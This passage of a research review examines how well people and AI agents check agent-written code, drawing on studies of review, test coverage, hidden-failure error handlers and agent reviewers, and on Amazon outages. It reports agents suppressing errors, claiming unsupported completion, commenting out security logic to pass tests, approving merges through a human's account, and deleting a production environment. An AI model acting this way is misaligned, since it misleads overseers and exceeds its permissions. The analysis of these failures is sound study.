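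The content of the comments differed far more. In those shared projects, 25.9% of human comments on agent pull requests were instructions to an agent, compared with 1.6% on human pull requests. Excluding these instructions and routine messages to automated systems, agent pull requests received about 0.43 human comments each, and human pull requests about 0.74. These counts still include comments like "lgtm" ("looks good to me") and "thanks", because Duma and colleagues couldn't reliably separate them from substantive feedback.

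Reviewers can also give instructions after reading the code carefully. The classifier looks for an agent's name together with a verb such as "fix" or "update", so it would count "@copilot fix this handler, it reports success when the insert fails" as steering, even though the reviewer who wrote it would have found the sort of error that others miss. The 25.9% is therefore not the share of comments that involved no evaluation.

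Zhong, Noei and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review*, found that discussions had 11.8% more rounds when people reviewed agent code than when they reviewed human code. The reviewers may have been paying closer attention, or they may have had to repeat instructions to the agent.

### Approvals that an agent submits

All of these counts are valid only if the activity on a human account is by a human. Adam Manji, technical lead of a London startup that builds credit-analysis software, found that this was no longer true at his company. *Who Approved This?* (Manji, 2026) compares GitHub's records of 786 pull requests merged between July and October 2026 with saved transcripts of agent sessions.

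The company was preparing for a security audit and required each merge to be approved from an account other than the author's. Excluding automatic dependency updates, which Manji counted separately, all 263 merges into the main version of the code from 3 October met this rule. But for 71 of them (27%), the only approval was one an agent had submitted through Manji's account. An agent session reviewed a colleague's pull request, checked that the automated tests had passed and approved it, and GitHub recorded the approval as Manji's.

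Manji made the decision on some of the 71 changes and the agent relayed it, while on others Manji left the decision to the agent. Manji didn't record which, so nobody can now tell which changes went in without a human decision.

The other 192 approvals came from the accounts of two engineers, who also worked with agents. One had agents read the changes and draft the review, then checked the agents' findings before posting anything. This engineer read "a good part of the diff, but not every line". That is real oversight, but a person who checks only what an agent reports may miss the same problems the agent missed.

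Both engineers thought review was most useful when they tested a change against something outside the code. One tried boundary values, meaning inputs at the edge of what the program should accept. The other reran a test that had passed in the automated checks, and it failed three times out of five. These are good ways to examine failure paths, but an approval doesn't show whether anyone used them.

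In another case, an engineer noticed that a wrong figure could pass as valid and approved two pull requests on condition that somebody fixed this. GitHub has no conditional approval, so it treated both reviews as ordinary approvals, and the changes were merged without the fix.

This case covers one company with three engineers, so it can't show how common the practice is. Manji also both directed the agents and managed the people who answered the questions. If agents were submitting reviews through people's accounts on public projects by early 2026, some of the apparent growth in human review would be agents reviewing agents. The researchers who count reviews on GitHub can't see the private transcripts that would show this.

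### Do reviewers look at error handling?

Several researchers have sorted review comments by subject, but without a separate category for error handling. *Understanding Dominant Themes in Reviewing Agentic AI-authored Code* (Haider and Zimmermann, 2026) used a language model to sort about 19,000 inline comments on agent pull requests into 12 themes. The largest theme, which covered functional correctness, logic and new features, had 38.5% of the comments. Testing had about 5%, and a theme that combined security, safety and reliability had 2.9%.

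A comment about the empty handler in the customer-record function could fall under any of these. The model and a human annotator also agreed on only 79% of the comments they both labelled. The paper doesn't describe removing comments by AI reviewers, which made up 72% of review comments on agent pull requests in the count by Duma and colleagues. The percentages may therefore reflect what AI reviewers write as much as what people notice.

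Cynthia and colleagues avoided both problems by excluding comments from bots and labelling 340 human comments by hand. Between 53% and 59% of comments, depending on the group of developers, were about making the code easier to maintain. Functional problems of all kinds accounted for 25% of core developers' comments and 18% of occasional contributors' comments. The categories closest to error handling were validation (detecting invalid values), resources (such as opening and releasing files or databases) and output (including error messages). Occasional contributors made no comments about resources, but this could be chance in such a small sample.

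Broader studies have the same limitation. Zhong and colleagues put every kind of bug under "defect detection". *From Code Review to Code Critique* (2026), which draws on 18,000 code reviews, puts 44.4% of human comments under "Correctness & Reliability". *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) cites work by Khelifi and colleagues in which people mostly guided agents on a project's conventions and context, and the median pull request had no inline comments.

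Even if somebody measured the share of review comments about error handling, it would be hard to interpret. A low share could mean that reviewers ignore failure paths or that agents handle them well. A reviewer who disconnects the database, sees the right error message and approves without commenting also leaves the same record as one who approves without opening the file.

There is some evidence that people catch these problems before merging. *On the Use of Agentic Coding* (2025) examines revisions to pull requests made with Claude Code and describes fixes that typically improved the handling of critical errors. In one project with several workers running in parallel, the revision added a way for a fatal error in one worker to reach the rest of the program immediately. The paper calls the agent's original approach "optimistic" because it often failed to distinguish recoverable errors from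 fatal ones.

In the survey by Rahman and colleagues, 55% of reviewers said that working through the critical cases themselves most often convinced them to approve an AI-authored pull request, compared with 29% for a human-authored one. They relied less on test coverage for AI-authored code. Rahman and colleagues didn't ask which cases reviewers considered critical, so a respondent could have been thinking of a database outage or of an unusual but valid order.

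## Error handling and its tests in code written by agents

When an engineer checks only the happy path, the project's existing tests, tests added by the agent, or a review by another agent may still catch faults in the failure paths. Researchers have measured all three on agents' code, but only some of that work deals specifically with error handling.

### How often agents change the tests

In *Test Coverage Analysis of Agentic Pull Requests*, Dipongkor, Baral and colleagues (2026) examined 4,882 agent pull requests in Python and Java from AIDev, the collection that Yu and colleagues used to study habituation. AIDev's data stop at 1 August 2025 (Li, Zhang and Hassan, 2026, *AIDev*), so the results describe agents that are now more than a year old.

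Of the 4,387 pull requests that changed program code, 49.6% also changed tests. The rest may still be well tested, because existing tests can run new lines too. To find out, Dipongkor and colleagues ran the projects' test suites on merged pull requests and recorded which added lines the tests executed. They managed this for 1,664 pull requests in Python and 213 in Java.

### Diff coverage

Their measure is diff coverage, the share of a change's executable lines that at least one test runs:

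diff coverage = covered changed lines ÷ all executable changed lines

Suppose an agent adds this version of the customer-record function, which keeps the record in a queue if the database is unreachable:

```python
def save_customer(record):
    try:
        database.insert(record)
    except ConnectionError:
        queue.append(record)
        return "Saved for later"
    return "Saved"
```

All seven lines are executable. A test that saves a valid record to a working database runs four of them: the `def` line, the `try` line, the insert and the last `return`. Diff coverage is 4 ÷ 7, or 57%, and the three missed lines are the whole failure path. If the same pull request adds 13 lines elsewhere that tests run in full, its diff coverage rises to 17 ÷ 20, or 85%, but the failure path is still untested. High diff coverage is weak evidence that tests cover the error handling.

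Existing tests covered 61.5% of the changed lines in Java but only 27.0% in Python. In 64.8% of the Python pull requests, these tests ran none of the changed lines.

In pull requests that changed both code and tests, the agents' tests raised average diff coverage from 70.5% to 86.1% in Java and from 24.8% to 34.5% in Python, but most of these pull requests showed no gain. In Java, many of those with no gain already had full coverage. In Python, about three quarters of those with no gain added new tests, but the tests ran none of the changed lines that existing tests had missed.

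Dipongkor and colleagues don't know why. Some of the new tests may have targeted other code. Some may not have run properly on the researchers' machines, and if so, the Python figures would understate how well the projects' own developers could test the changes.

### Are error-handling lines tested less than other lines?

Dipongkor and colleagues also sorted the added lines by type. The table shows the share of each type that no test ran, counting both existing tests and those the agent wrote. "Try-catch" is the general term for the `try` and `except` construction in the example, and a "throw" statement (`raise` in Python) signals an error.

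| Type of line | Missed in Python | Missed in Java |
|---|---|---|
| Assignment | 63.1% of 9,472 | 16.1% of 671 |
| Method call | 73.6% of 4,516 | 36.7% of 403 |
| Return | 71.4% of 2,189 | 39.8% of 367 |
| Try-catch | 81.0% of 1,356 | 86.0% of 43 |
| Throw | 82.3% of 536 | 67.5% of 80 |

In Python, tests missed 81.0% of error handling, compared with 73.6% of method calls and 63.1% of assignments. Error handling was somewhat less tested than ordinary code, but tests missed most of the ordinary code too. They missed an even larger share, 90.2%, of the 204 `continue` statements, which skip to the next item in a loop, often because the current one is unusual.

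The Python gap may look smaller than it is because some changes have no test coverage at all, so every line in them counts as missed, whatever its type. If, for illustration, 55% of each type of line came from such changes, tests would have missed 18% of assignments, 41% of method calls and 58% of try-catch lines in the remaining changes. That gap would be large and closer to the Java pattern.

The gap is already large in Java, but it is based on only 43 try-catch lines, of which tests missed 37. If the lines were independent, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 73% to 93%. The real uncertainty is greater because lines from the same pull request tend to be tested or missed together. The lines also came from only ten projects, which were smaller than most of the Java projects in the collection.

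The try-catch category doesn't match error handling exactly, either. Each line was labeled by the most specific construct containing it, so an assignment inside an error handler probably counted as an assignment. Throw statements are a cleaner measure because they normally run only when the program has detected a problem. Tests missed most of them in both languages.

These findings don't show that agents neglect failure paths more than people do, because Dipongkor and colleagues didn't measure human pull requests. People's tests might well have the same gap, given how often Yuan and colleagues traced catastrophic failures to faults in error handlers that a simple test would have exposed. The data do show that when an engineer accepts an agent's change after checking only the happy path, the automated tests usually haven't run its error handling either.

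### Error handling that hides a failure

An untested handler may still work. The more serious possibility is a handler that conceals the failure, as the empty one in the original customer-record function did. A handler can do this even if it looks more responsible:

```python
def save_order(order):
    try:
        database.insert(order)
    except Exception:
        log.warning("order not saved")
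    return {"status": "ok"}
```

This function logs the problem but returns "ok" whether or not the database stored the order. A shop's checkout program that calls it could therefore charge a customer's card and send a confirmation for an order the database never stored. The only trace would be a line in a log, which may sit among thousands of other warnings.

In *AIRA*, Parris (2026) uses a similar example and argues that AI-generated code tends to fail in this way. Parris calls the missing property "failure truthfulness", meaning that a program's outputs accurately show whether it succeeded. AIRA is a program that scans source code for 15 kinds of pattern that could violate this property, such as returning success after a critical failure or catching every exception and carrying on. It checks 13 of them automatically and leaves two to a human reviewer.

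In the largest comparison, Parris scanned 955 files attributed to coding agents and 955 human files, matched by programming language and size:

| | Agent files | Human files |
|---|---|---|
| Serious findings | 415 | 231 |
| Serious findings per file | 0.435 | 0.242 |
| Per file, JavaScript | 0.682 | 0.367 |
| Per file, Python | 0.293 | 0.129 |
| Per file, TypeScript | 0.319 | 0.224 |

The agent files had 1.8 times as many serious findings as the human files, and had more in all three languages. Agent files failed the exception-handling check more often (263 against 185), but human files did worse on unsupervised background tasks (96 against 80), and several other checks were about even. A scanner that flagged anything written in an AI's style would probably not produce such mixed results.

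These findings call for caution, though, because Parris is the only author, built the scanner and chose its checks to detect the failures that Parris's own theory predicts. The severity ratings are automatic, and 11 of the 13 automated checks each gave all their findings the same rating. A "serious" rating therefore mostly reflects which check was triggered, not the judgement of someone who had read the code.

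That matters because some of these handlers are reasonable. If `save_order` recorded a page view instead of an order, it would be sensible to catch the error and carry on, since a failure to count visitors shouldn't stop customers from using the shop. Parris acknowledges that some flagged patterns are harmless. If agents write more of these harmless handlers than people do, a closer reading would remove part of the excess.

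The two sets of files may also differ in age. In an earlier pilot with 300 files on each side, the human code came from projects with no activity since January 2022, while the agent code was from 2025. The larger comparison didn't match files by age. Programming habits and libraries change over several years, and people have had more time to find and fix the worst error handlers in code that has been in use longer.

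The pilot also showed how much a few files can affect the results. Its overall ratio was 1.3, and Python was about even. Human TypeScript files looked worse than agent ones until Parris excluded one file that accounted for 22 of the human files' 32 serious findings. A gap of 415 to 231 would be far too large to be due to chance if findings were independent, but they cluster in files and projects.

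The AIRA result is moderate evidence that agents' code from 2025 contained more handlers that could hide a failure. It isn't fully independent of the coverage study, because Parris's agent files also came from AIDev. The scanner is open source and its main mode gives the same result every time, so others could rerun the comparison and have programmers judge a random sample of the findings.

### Does training reward hidden failures?

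Parris proposes that the pattern comes from how companies train AI models. Human raters penalise a crash more heavily than a wrong or incomplete result, because the crash is obvious. Over many rounds of training, a model could learn to write code that keeps running whatever happens. Automatic checks that only require a script to finish could have the same effect.

This hypothesis is plausible, but AIRA doesn't test it. Comparing agent files with human files can show a difference but not its cause. Models could also have learned broad exception handlers from public code, where such handlers are common. Or agents may suppress errors because users ask them to "make the error go away".

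User reports offer some independent evidence of the behavior. Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *What Breaks When LLMs Code?*, searched 16,586 issues that people had filed about AI coding tools and confirmed 547 safety failures during ordinary work. When agents couldn't complete a task, they often suppressed errors or claimed without support that they had finished. In one incident, an agent got around failing tests by commenting out security logic. But people file issues when something has gone wrong, so these reports can't show how often agents behave this way. They also don't compare agents with human programmers or show whether training was the cause.

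Nogueira and Vieira (2026), in *Unreliable in Practice?*, classified 86,726 samples of AI-generated code that failed to compile or crashed, and found that the code often omitted basic input validation. A missing check tends to produce a visible failure, whereas Parris describes hidden ones. However, programs that hid their failures wouldn't have crashed and so couldn't have entered the sample, which means the study can't show which problem is more common.

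As a better test, Parris suggests giving a model the same programming tasks before and after training on human feedback. If the trained version wrote more handlers that conceal failures, that would support the hypothesis. If both versions wrote them equally often, imitation of human code would be the more likely explanation.

### Tests written by the same agent

Developers who take passing tests as proof of correctness are relying on whoever wrote the tests. When that is the agent, the tests can repeat its mistakes. An agent that has just written `save_order` might add this test:

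```python
def test_save_order_during_outage():
    database.disconnect()
    assert save_order(order) == {"status": "ok"}
```

The test makes the database fail, runs the error handler and passes. With this test, every line of the function is covered. But the test requires the wrong answer, so a developer who later corrected the function would see the test fail and might undo the correction.

*Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate* (2026) describes real cases in which a model mistook a bug for the intended behavior and wrote a test that asserted the buggy behavior. When models wrote tests from buggy code, coverage was only weakly related to how many bugs the tests caught.

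Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026), in *On the risk of coding before testing*, measured how much the order of coding and testing matters. They had five models write solutions to short programming tasks and kept those that ran without crashing but gave some wrong answers. They dropped any that failed more than half of the reference tests, and for each task chose the one that failed the fewest. This left silent defects that were fairly hard to find.

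Tests that a model wrote after the faulty code detected 14% of the faults, while tests written independently of the code detected 25%. Asking the model to reason step by step didn't appear to help. Most of the models were small, such as GPT-5-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, so the exact rates may not apply to the agents that engineers use for larger tasks.

The difference between 14% and 25% shows the effect of seeing the faulty code. Even the independent tests may have missed some faults because a model can misread or overlook the same requirement twice. If the request doesn't mention database outages, an agent may leave them out of both the code and the tests, whichever it writes first. However, the 25% is low partly because the faults chosen were hard, so it doesn't measure how common these repeated oversights are.

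Current agents also gain little from their own tests on larger tasks. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Cuadron and Gupta (2026) gave ten models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, 280 chains of 20 requests based on the histories of real Python projects. Each request built on the code the agent had left after the previous one. Hidden tests, based on those written by the projects' developers, graded every step, and the agents were not told the results.

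The agents ran tests before 97% of their submissions. Overall, 8.6% of submissions failed the hidden tests for their request, compared with 8.3% of those that followed a passing run of the agent's tests. A passing run was therefore almost no evidence that the work was right.

Undetected mistakes also led to more mistakes. A request that started from broken code failed about twice as often as one that started from working code, and the agents ended with fully working code in only 51% of the chains.

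### Agents reviewing agents' code

A team could ask a second agent to review each change. Cuadron and Gupta tested this by pairing wrong implementations from the chains with correct ones of the same requests by the same model. They collected 109 pairs from each of the ten models, and all ten models reviewed every implementation without being told which model had written it. The reviewers could write and run their own tests before accepting or rejecting the code.

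Over 21,800 reviews, they were right 53% of the time, where guessing would have given 50%.

| Reviewer | Wrong code accepted | Correct code rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 77.0% | 7.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 88.9% | 2.8% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 90.5% | 1.2% |
| Kimi K3 | 92.4% | 3.5% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 92.9% | 1.2% |
| GLM-5.3 | 94.4% | 1.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 94.8% | 1.6% |
| GPT-5.6 | 54.9% | 41.5% |
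| GPT-6.1 | 41.6% | 57.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 40.4% | 58.4% |

Seven of the models approved nearly all the code. The three GPT models rejected more of the wrong code, but only because they rejected more code overall, including about half of the correct code.

Claude Opus 5.5 was the best at telling the two apart, but even its approval is weak evidence that a change is correct. If 8.6% of changes are wrong, as in the chains, its approval lowers the chance that a change is wrong only to about 7.3%. A rejection is more informative, raising the chance to about 22%, but nearly four out of five rejections would still be false alarms.

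Some models also accepted their own code more often than other models' code. The GPT models accepted 68–82% of their own wrong implementations, compared with 37–52% of those by other models. They also accepted their own correct code more often, by about the same margin, so they were no worse at telling right from wrong in their own work. Opus 5.5 accepted 91% of its own wrong code and 75% of other models'. Four of the ten models showed no clear difference between their own code and others'.

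A team that switches to a different model as reviewer may therefore avoid some of this leniency, but it shouldn't expect the new reviewer to be accurate.

The experiment was probably harder than some real reviews. Many of the wrong implementations broke something that an earlier request had introduced, and a reviewer looking at the current request might have had no way to know it existed. Some of the code counted as wrong may also have been acceptable. When Cuadron and Gupta had a model re-examine the doubtful failures in the chains, it attributed about a sixth of all failures to hidden tests that were stricter than the specification or conflicted with it. Both problems would make the reviewers look worse than they are.

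The agents were much better at fixing mistakes than at noticing them. When they were told only that verification had failed, they repaired between a third and a half of their failed requests in one attempt. Giving them this message after every failed request raised the share of completed chains from 51% to 59%.

Parris came closer to testing a review of error handling by asking a language model to apply the AIRA checks to three files. The model marked as passed 17 of the 22 checks that the scanner had marked as failed. Parris concludes that AI reviewers overlook hidden failures just as AI programmers create them. This assumes the scanner was right each time, but nobody independently examined the disputed cases, so some of the 17 could be false alarms that the model correctly dismissed.

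Cuadron and Gupta's much larger experiment can't settle the matter, because it measured correctness in general. A reviewer might spot a faulty handler like the one in `save_order` more easily than a broken feature from an earlier request, since the mistake is visible in a few lines of code. The hidden tests may also have missed such mistakes. If the developers never tested a database outage, `save_order` would count as correct, and an agent that rejected it for reporting "ok" after a failed save would be marked wrong.

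## Workload and understanding when an agent writes the code

Neither an agent's own tests nor a second agent's review reliably finds mistakes, so an engineer still has to judge the code, which is hard without knowing how it works. Engineers learn a lot about a function by writing it by hand, but when they supervise an agent, they can get that knowledge only by reading the code.

### Building a browser game with an agent or a chatbot

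In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) had 54 computer science students at two US universities build "zic-zac-zoe", a variant of tic-tac-toe on a five-by-five board. Players place two symbols per turn and win by filling a row or column. Students had up to 50 minutes, and nobody told them they would be asked about the code afterward.

Half the students used a coding agent that edited their files directly. The others had a chatbot that couldn't see their code and gave only generic snippets of a few lines, so they had to write the program themselves or adapt the snippets. The experiment therefore compares using an agent to having limited AI help, not to working alone. Both tools used GPT-4.1, which is now an old model.

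Agent users finished faster and with more accurate games. All the students then answered 12 questions about their own program, without access to the code except for snippets in the questions. A language model tailored the questions to each student's program, with three of each type:

| What the question asked | Agent users | Chatbot users | Effect size (Cohen's d) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which names of functions, page elements and styles are in your program? | 70% | 79% | 0.59 |
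| Which of these two equivalent snippets is in your program? | 59% | 96% | 1.87 |
| What is this piece of code for? | 63% | 86% | 0.83 |
| What would happen if this code changed in a certain way? | 74% | 75% | 0.03 |

Cohen's d measures the gap between the groups in standard deviations, and 0.8 is conventionally considered large. Across the four types, agent users averaged about 67% and chatbot users about 84%.

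The widest gap is the least worrying, because the two snippets do the same thing. Forgetting such a detail doesn't show a lack of understanding, just as with the number of functions in the Excel script. The gap on questions about what the code is for matters more, because students had the code in front of them and agent users still got more than a third of them wrong.

The questions about changes come closest to covering failure paths. In one, the script uses the name `status` to find the line showing whose turn it is, and students had to say what would happen if somebody renamed that line in the page but not in the script. The correct answer was that the line would never update. Agent users were as good as chatbot users at predicting this kind of breakage. Balepur and colleagues suggest that the questions may have been too easy, but chatbot users got a quarter of them wrong, more than for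 any other type. With so few students, a true gap of 15 points in either direction is plausible.

Agent users also had more code to understand. Their JavaScript files averaged 125 lines, compared with 83 for chatbot users, probably because they had completed more of the game. Agent users with shorter files tended to understand their code better, so file length may explain part of the difference in understanding between the groups.

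### Extending the game without the agent

Students then had 20 minutes to extend their own game, this time with only the chatbot available to everyone. They had to add a win for holding all four corners, colour the symbols and create a reset button. Despite their weaker comprehension, students who had previously used the agent scored about 4 points higher out of 100, with a 95% confidence interval from 16 points lower to 24 points higher.

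Balepur and colleagues explain this as two effects that roughly cancel out. In their statistical model, starting from a more accurate game raised agent users' scores by about 18 points, and weaker comprehension lowered them by about 20. A further 6 or 7 points in agent users' favour, which neither effect explains, could easily be chance. Controlling for the accuracy of the initial game removes the first effect and leaves agent users behind by roughly 14 points on these figures.

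This reversal is weaker evidence than the comprehension scores. The researchers randomly assigned the tools but not the accuracy of the initial game. Chatbot users needed some skill to produce a good game, while agent users did well whatever their skill. Among students with equally good games, the chatbot users were therefore better programmers, on average, than the agent users. The model adjusts for scores on a 12-question web programming quiz, but the quiz can't capture all of that difference.

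An engineer who uses an agent also starts with better code but understands it less well. The experiment showed no sign that this combination leaves people worse off when they extend a small program immediately. Weak understanding could do more harm in a larger program or after several months.

### Students who accepted edits automatically

Agent users could accept changes file by file, accept them all at once, or override them. If they sent another prompt without choosing, the interface accepted the pending changes automatically. The six students who did this averaged 62% on the comprehension questions, compared with 78% for the seven who accepted changes file by file.

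Balepur and colleagues call this analysis exploratory. The groups are tiny, and students who used both methods count in both groups. Those who reviewed each file had also done better on the web programming quiz (71% against 60%). The association remained after adjusting for quiz scores, but students more interested in the code may have reviewed it more and remembered it better. Even the file-by-file reviewers scored below the average chatbot user, which suggests that this kind of review doesn't fully replace writing the code.

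Some students felt no need to review changes because they could preview the game in the browser. One said, "I didn't have to think at all." Participants in the Excel sessions reasoned the same way and considered a correct workbook enough.

The students had a fair idea of how well they understood their code. Their own ratings explained about a third of the variation in comprehension scores. But in the booking-system experiment, programmers were almost as confident when they had missed a defect as when they had resolved it. People probably notice more easily that they haven't followed some code than that it contains an error. A reviewer should therefore take it seriously when an engineer admits to not really knowing how a change works.

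### Learning a skill and understanding your own code

Understanding a particular program is different from learning a skill. An engineer may know how exceptions work in Python but not know that `save_customer` ignores them, because an agent wrote the function. They could find this out by reading the function for a minute, but an engineer who never learned how exceptions work would not see the problem.

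Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, measured skill in 52 programmers, most of them professionals or freelancers, who had never used Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once. They randomly gave half of the programmers a chat assistant that could see their code and write complete solutions. Both groups could search the web. Everyone had up to 35 minutes for two tasks, with instructions to work as fast as possible, and then took a quiz on Trio without AI.

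The AI group scored 4.15 points lower on a 27-point scale (d = 0.74). The paper describes this as a 17% difference, although 4.15 out of 27 is closer to 15%. The AI group wasn't significantly faster on average, but everyone in it finished the second task, while four of the 26 people without AI ran out of time.

The gap was largest on debugging questions and smallest on code reading, in an analysis the researchers hadn't planned. They think the group without AI learned more about debugging because it had more practice resolving errors. The median participant in that group ran into three errors, compared with one in the AI group. If they are right, engineers whose agent removes most errors before they see them get less of the practice that would help them catch the rest.

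Shen and Tamkin watched screen recordings of the AI group and sorted participants by how they used the assistant:

| Way of using AI | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had AI write the code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Asked only conceptual questions and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
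| Had AI write everything | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Started with questions, then handed over all the coding | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Repeatedly asked AI to debug or check the code | 4 | 31 min | 24% |

These groups are very small, and participants chose their own approach, so the better learners may have been more curious or more skilled. Still, the groups in the first and fourth rows both had the AI write the code, and the group that then asked about it took only four and a half minutes longer. An engineer could also ask an agent about the code it writes. Repeatedly asking the AI to fix things was associated with the lowest scores and the longest times.

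Shen and Tamkin expect agents to harm learning more than a chat assistant does, because agents require even less participation. This is plausible, but their experiment didn't test it. Participants also had less reason to learn Trio than an employee who would soon need it, and one wrote afterwards, "I feel like I got lazy."

### Less time and less reported effort

Agents can make the work much easier. In *From Assistants to Agents*, Appelt and Glauben (2026) gave 24 developers tasks in an unfamiliar codebase. Compared with Copilot Ask, an assistant that answers questions in the editor, GitHub Copilot's agent reduced average completion time by 61.7% and reported workload by 57.4%, but didn't significantly improve correctness.

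If correctness stayed about the same, this is a very good result for the agent, since developers finished in less than half the time. But 24 people are too few to rule out a moderate change in correctness in either direction.

The workload figure comes from the NASA Task Load Index, a questionnaire on which people rate things like mental demand, effort and frustration after a task. Someone who accepts an agent's code without reading it will report a low workload, so the fall in workload doesn't show whether checking became easier or developers did less of it. Appelt and Glauben observed a shift from active collaboration to passive supervision, which suggests that less checking explains at least some of the fall.

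Less work per task may not mean less work per day. One software professional in *Technostress in the Age of AI* (2026) said bosses now assigned more work with less time to do it. Scientific American's *AI was supposed to save coders time* describes research at a US technology company where employees took on more tasks and worked longer hours after adopting AI. An engineer in that position has less time to check each change.

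### How checking can get harder while the work feels easier

When engineers write code by hand, they work out how it behaves as they go, so they already know most of what they need to check it. With an agent, they skip the writing but have to work out the code's behaviour during the check. The invented numbers below show how total effort can fall while checking takes longer:

| | By hand | Agent, full check | Agent, usual 10-minute check |
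|---|---|---|---|
| Writing code or instructions | 60 min | 5 min | 5 min |
| Checking | 10 min | 25 min | 10 min |
| Total | 70 min | 30 min | 15 min |

The engineer in the last column spends as much time checking as before, and may feel just as careful, but does less than half the checking the agent's code needs. On a workload questionnaire, this engineer would probably report a lower workload than the one who did the full check.

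Some professionals report that checking has become harder. In *Technostress in the Age of AI*, one participant said that reviewing plausible AI code with subtle mistakes took longer than writing the feature from scratch would have. A participant in *The Psychological Costs of Artificial Intelligence Adoption in Software Engineering* (2026) felt accountable for the result, read it "line by line" and found the work more demanding than before. Others in the technostress study reported no such difficulty.

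White, Rose and colleagues (2026), in *Feeling Easier, Working Harder*, measured the effort of reading code more directly. Twenty students read Java programs of about 30 to 70 lines, some with the Gemini chatbot and some without, and answered questions about them. Every few seconds, a small motor buzzed on each student's shoulder or arm, and the student pressed a button. People respond more slowly when their main task takes more mental effort.

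Reaction times were 11.2% longer with AI, even after the researchers excluded periods when students were typing. The students' workload ratings didn't change significantly, which suggests they didn't notice the extra effort. They also didn't report that the work felt easier, so the evidence supports only half of the paper's title. Comprehension was almost identical, at 3.22 out of 4 with AI and 3.23 without. Students got perfect scores on about half the tasks, so the questions may have been too easy to reveal a difference.

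White and colleagues think the extra load came from reading the code while also judging the AI's explanation of it, but it could also have come from having more text to read. Reaction times remained 6.9% longer during the questions, when students no longer had the AI but could still see the code. Roughly a quarter of students said they had let the AI's explanation replace reading the code, so some may have been reading the code properly for the first time during the questions.

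This result seems to conflict with the experiment by Burelli and colleagues, in which a brain measure suggested slightly lower effort with ChatGPT. But their students wrote code, while the students in this experiment only read it. AI could well reduce the effort of writing code and increase the effort of reading it, though both experiments were small and measured effort differently.

In *When Help Hurts*, Fan, Liu and colleagues (2026) had sixty participants do three Python tasks under different conditions: AI suggestions in the editor, an AI chat, a structured form of prompting, or no AI. All the AI versions used the same model. AI reduced workload, saved time and improved correctness, but stress and fatigue still rose over the session. What the paper calls "verification load" statistically accounted for part of the rise.

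The measure of verification load combined failed runs, the time before the code first compiled, how much code participants rewrote, pauses, and switches between activities. These are reasonable signs of effort spent on checking and repair, but a programmer may also pause because they are stuck or waiting. The measure might partly reflect how badly a task was going, which would be stressful even without much checking. The finding is moderate evidence that checking AI code is tiring, but it comes from one session of short tasks.

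### Did these experiments test error handling?

To judge an error handler, an engineer needs to know how the rest of the program uses its result. The `save_order` function, which logs a failed save and returns "ok", might look acceptable until the engineer remembers that the checkout program treats "ok" as a completed order. Someone who doesn't know what the parts of a program are for will have trouble noticing the problem. People who let AI write their code will therefore probably judge its failure paths less well, but these experiments include no results for error handling.

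Zic-zac-zoe has no database, files or network connection that could fail. The scoring covered some unusual situations, such as a click on an occupied square, a click after the game has ended, and a draw. But the task description mentioned all three, so handling them shows little about handling failures it didn't mention.

Shen and Tamkin came closer to measuring error handling. In their second task, programmers had to retrieve records and handle missing ones. The quiz also covered error handling as one of seven concepts, with questions such as how an uncaught exception in one task affects the task that started it. The paper doesn't give separate scores for these questions. The four people who started with questions and then handed over the coding did badly mainly because they hadn't learned the concepts in the second task, but those included more than error handling.

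In an earlier pilot, several programmers working without AI struggled to write `try` and `except` blocks. The researchers wanted to measure knowledge of Trio rather than basic Python, so they added syntax hints to the main study. As a result, the study can't show whether programmers need AI's help to write an ordinary error handler.

To test understanding of error handling, researchers could easily adapt the zic-zac-zoe study's questions about changes. They could show people the line in their own program that saves a record and ask what the user would see if the save failed. Agent users did as well as chatbot users on the original questions, so it isn't obvious that they would do worse on this one.

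## Outages, reverts and later fixes after agent code is merged

If engineers check agents' code less closely, the software should eventually get worse, which could lead to more outages, more reverts, or more bugs to fix later. The best-known outages that people have linked to AI coding tools happened at Amazon.

### A 13-hour interruption at Amazon Web Services

In February 2026, the Financial Times reported that Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business, had suffered a 13-hour interruption the previous December. According to four people familiar with the matter, engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, make certain changes, and the agent chose to "delete and recreate the environment" (quoted in Orosz, 2026, *Are AI agents actually slowing us down?*).

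Amazon replied that the interruption had affected one service, a tool for viewing AWS costs, in one of 39 geographic regions. It blamed user error, specifically "misconfigured access controls". It also said the newspaper's claim of a second AWS outage was entirely false.

The two accounts of the December incident are compatible, because an agent can choose a destructive action and a misconfigured role can permit it. Amazon fairly points out that a person with the same permissions could have done the same damage, but the permissions don't explain why the agent attempted the deletion or why nobody stopped it. A senior AWS employee quoted in Tom's Hardware's *AWS outages caused by AI coding bot blunder, report claims* said, "The engineers let the AI resolve an issue without intervention."

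Weak supervision may therefore have contributed to the outage. However, it was supervision of the agent's actions, not of code it had written.

### Retail outages in March 2026

The Financial Times reported that four high-severity incidents had hit Amazon's shopping site in a single week. One, on 5 March, kept shoppers from checking out for about six hours. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that a briefing note for an internal meeting listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a longer series of incidents, but that someone deleted the reference before the meeting.

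In its reply, Amazon said that only one of the incidents involved AI tools and that none involved AI-written code. In that one case, an engineer had followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon also called the cause "unrelated to AI", which is hard to reconcile with its own description, because the tool's bad advice contributed to the incident even though the engineer made the decision.

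NDTV summarises a Business Insider report on internal documents that describe two of the incidents. On 2 March, customers saw incorrect delivery times, and Amazon lost about 120,000 orders. The documents attribute this partly to Q, Amazon's AI assistant, so it is probably the incident with the outdated wiki. Amazon lost 6.3 million orders in the outage on 5 March, after somebody deployed a change without following the formal documentation and approval process.

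| Incident | What reportedly went wrong | Kind of problem | Documented role of unchecked error handling |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025, AWS cost tool | An agent deleted an environment, using a misconfigured role | Excessive permissions and an unsupervised action | None |
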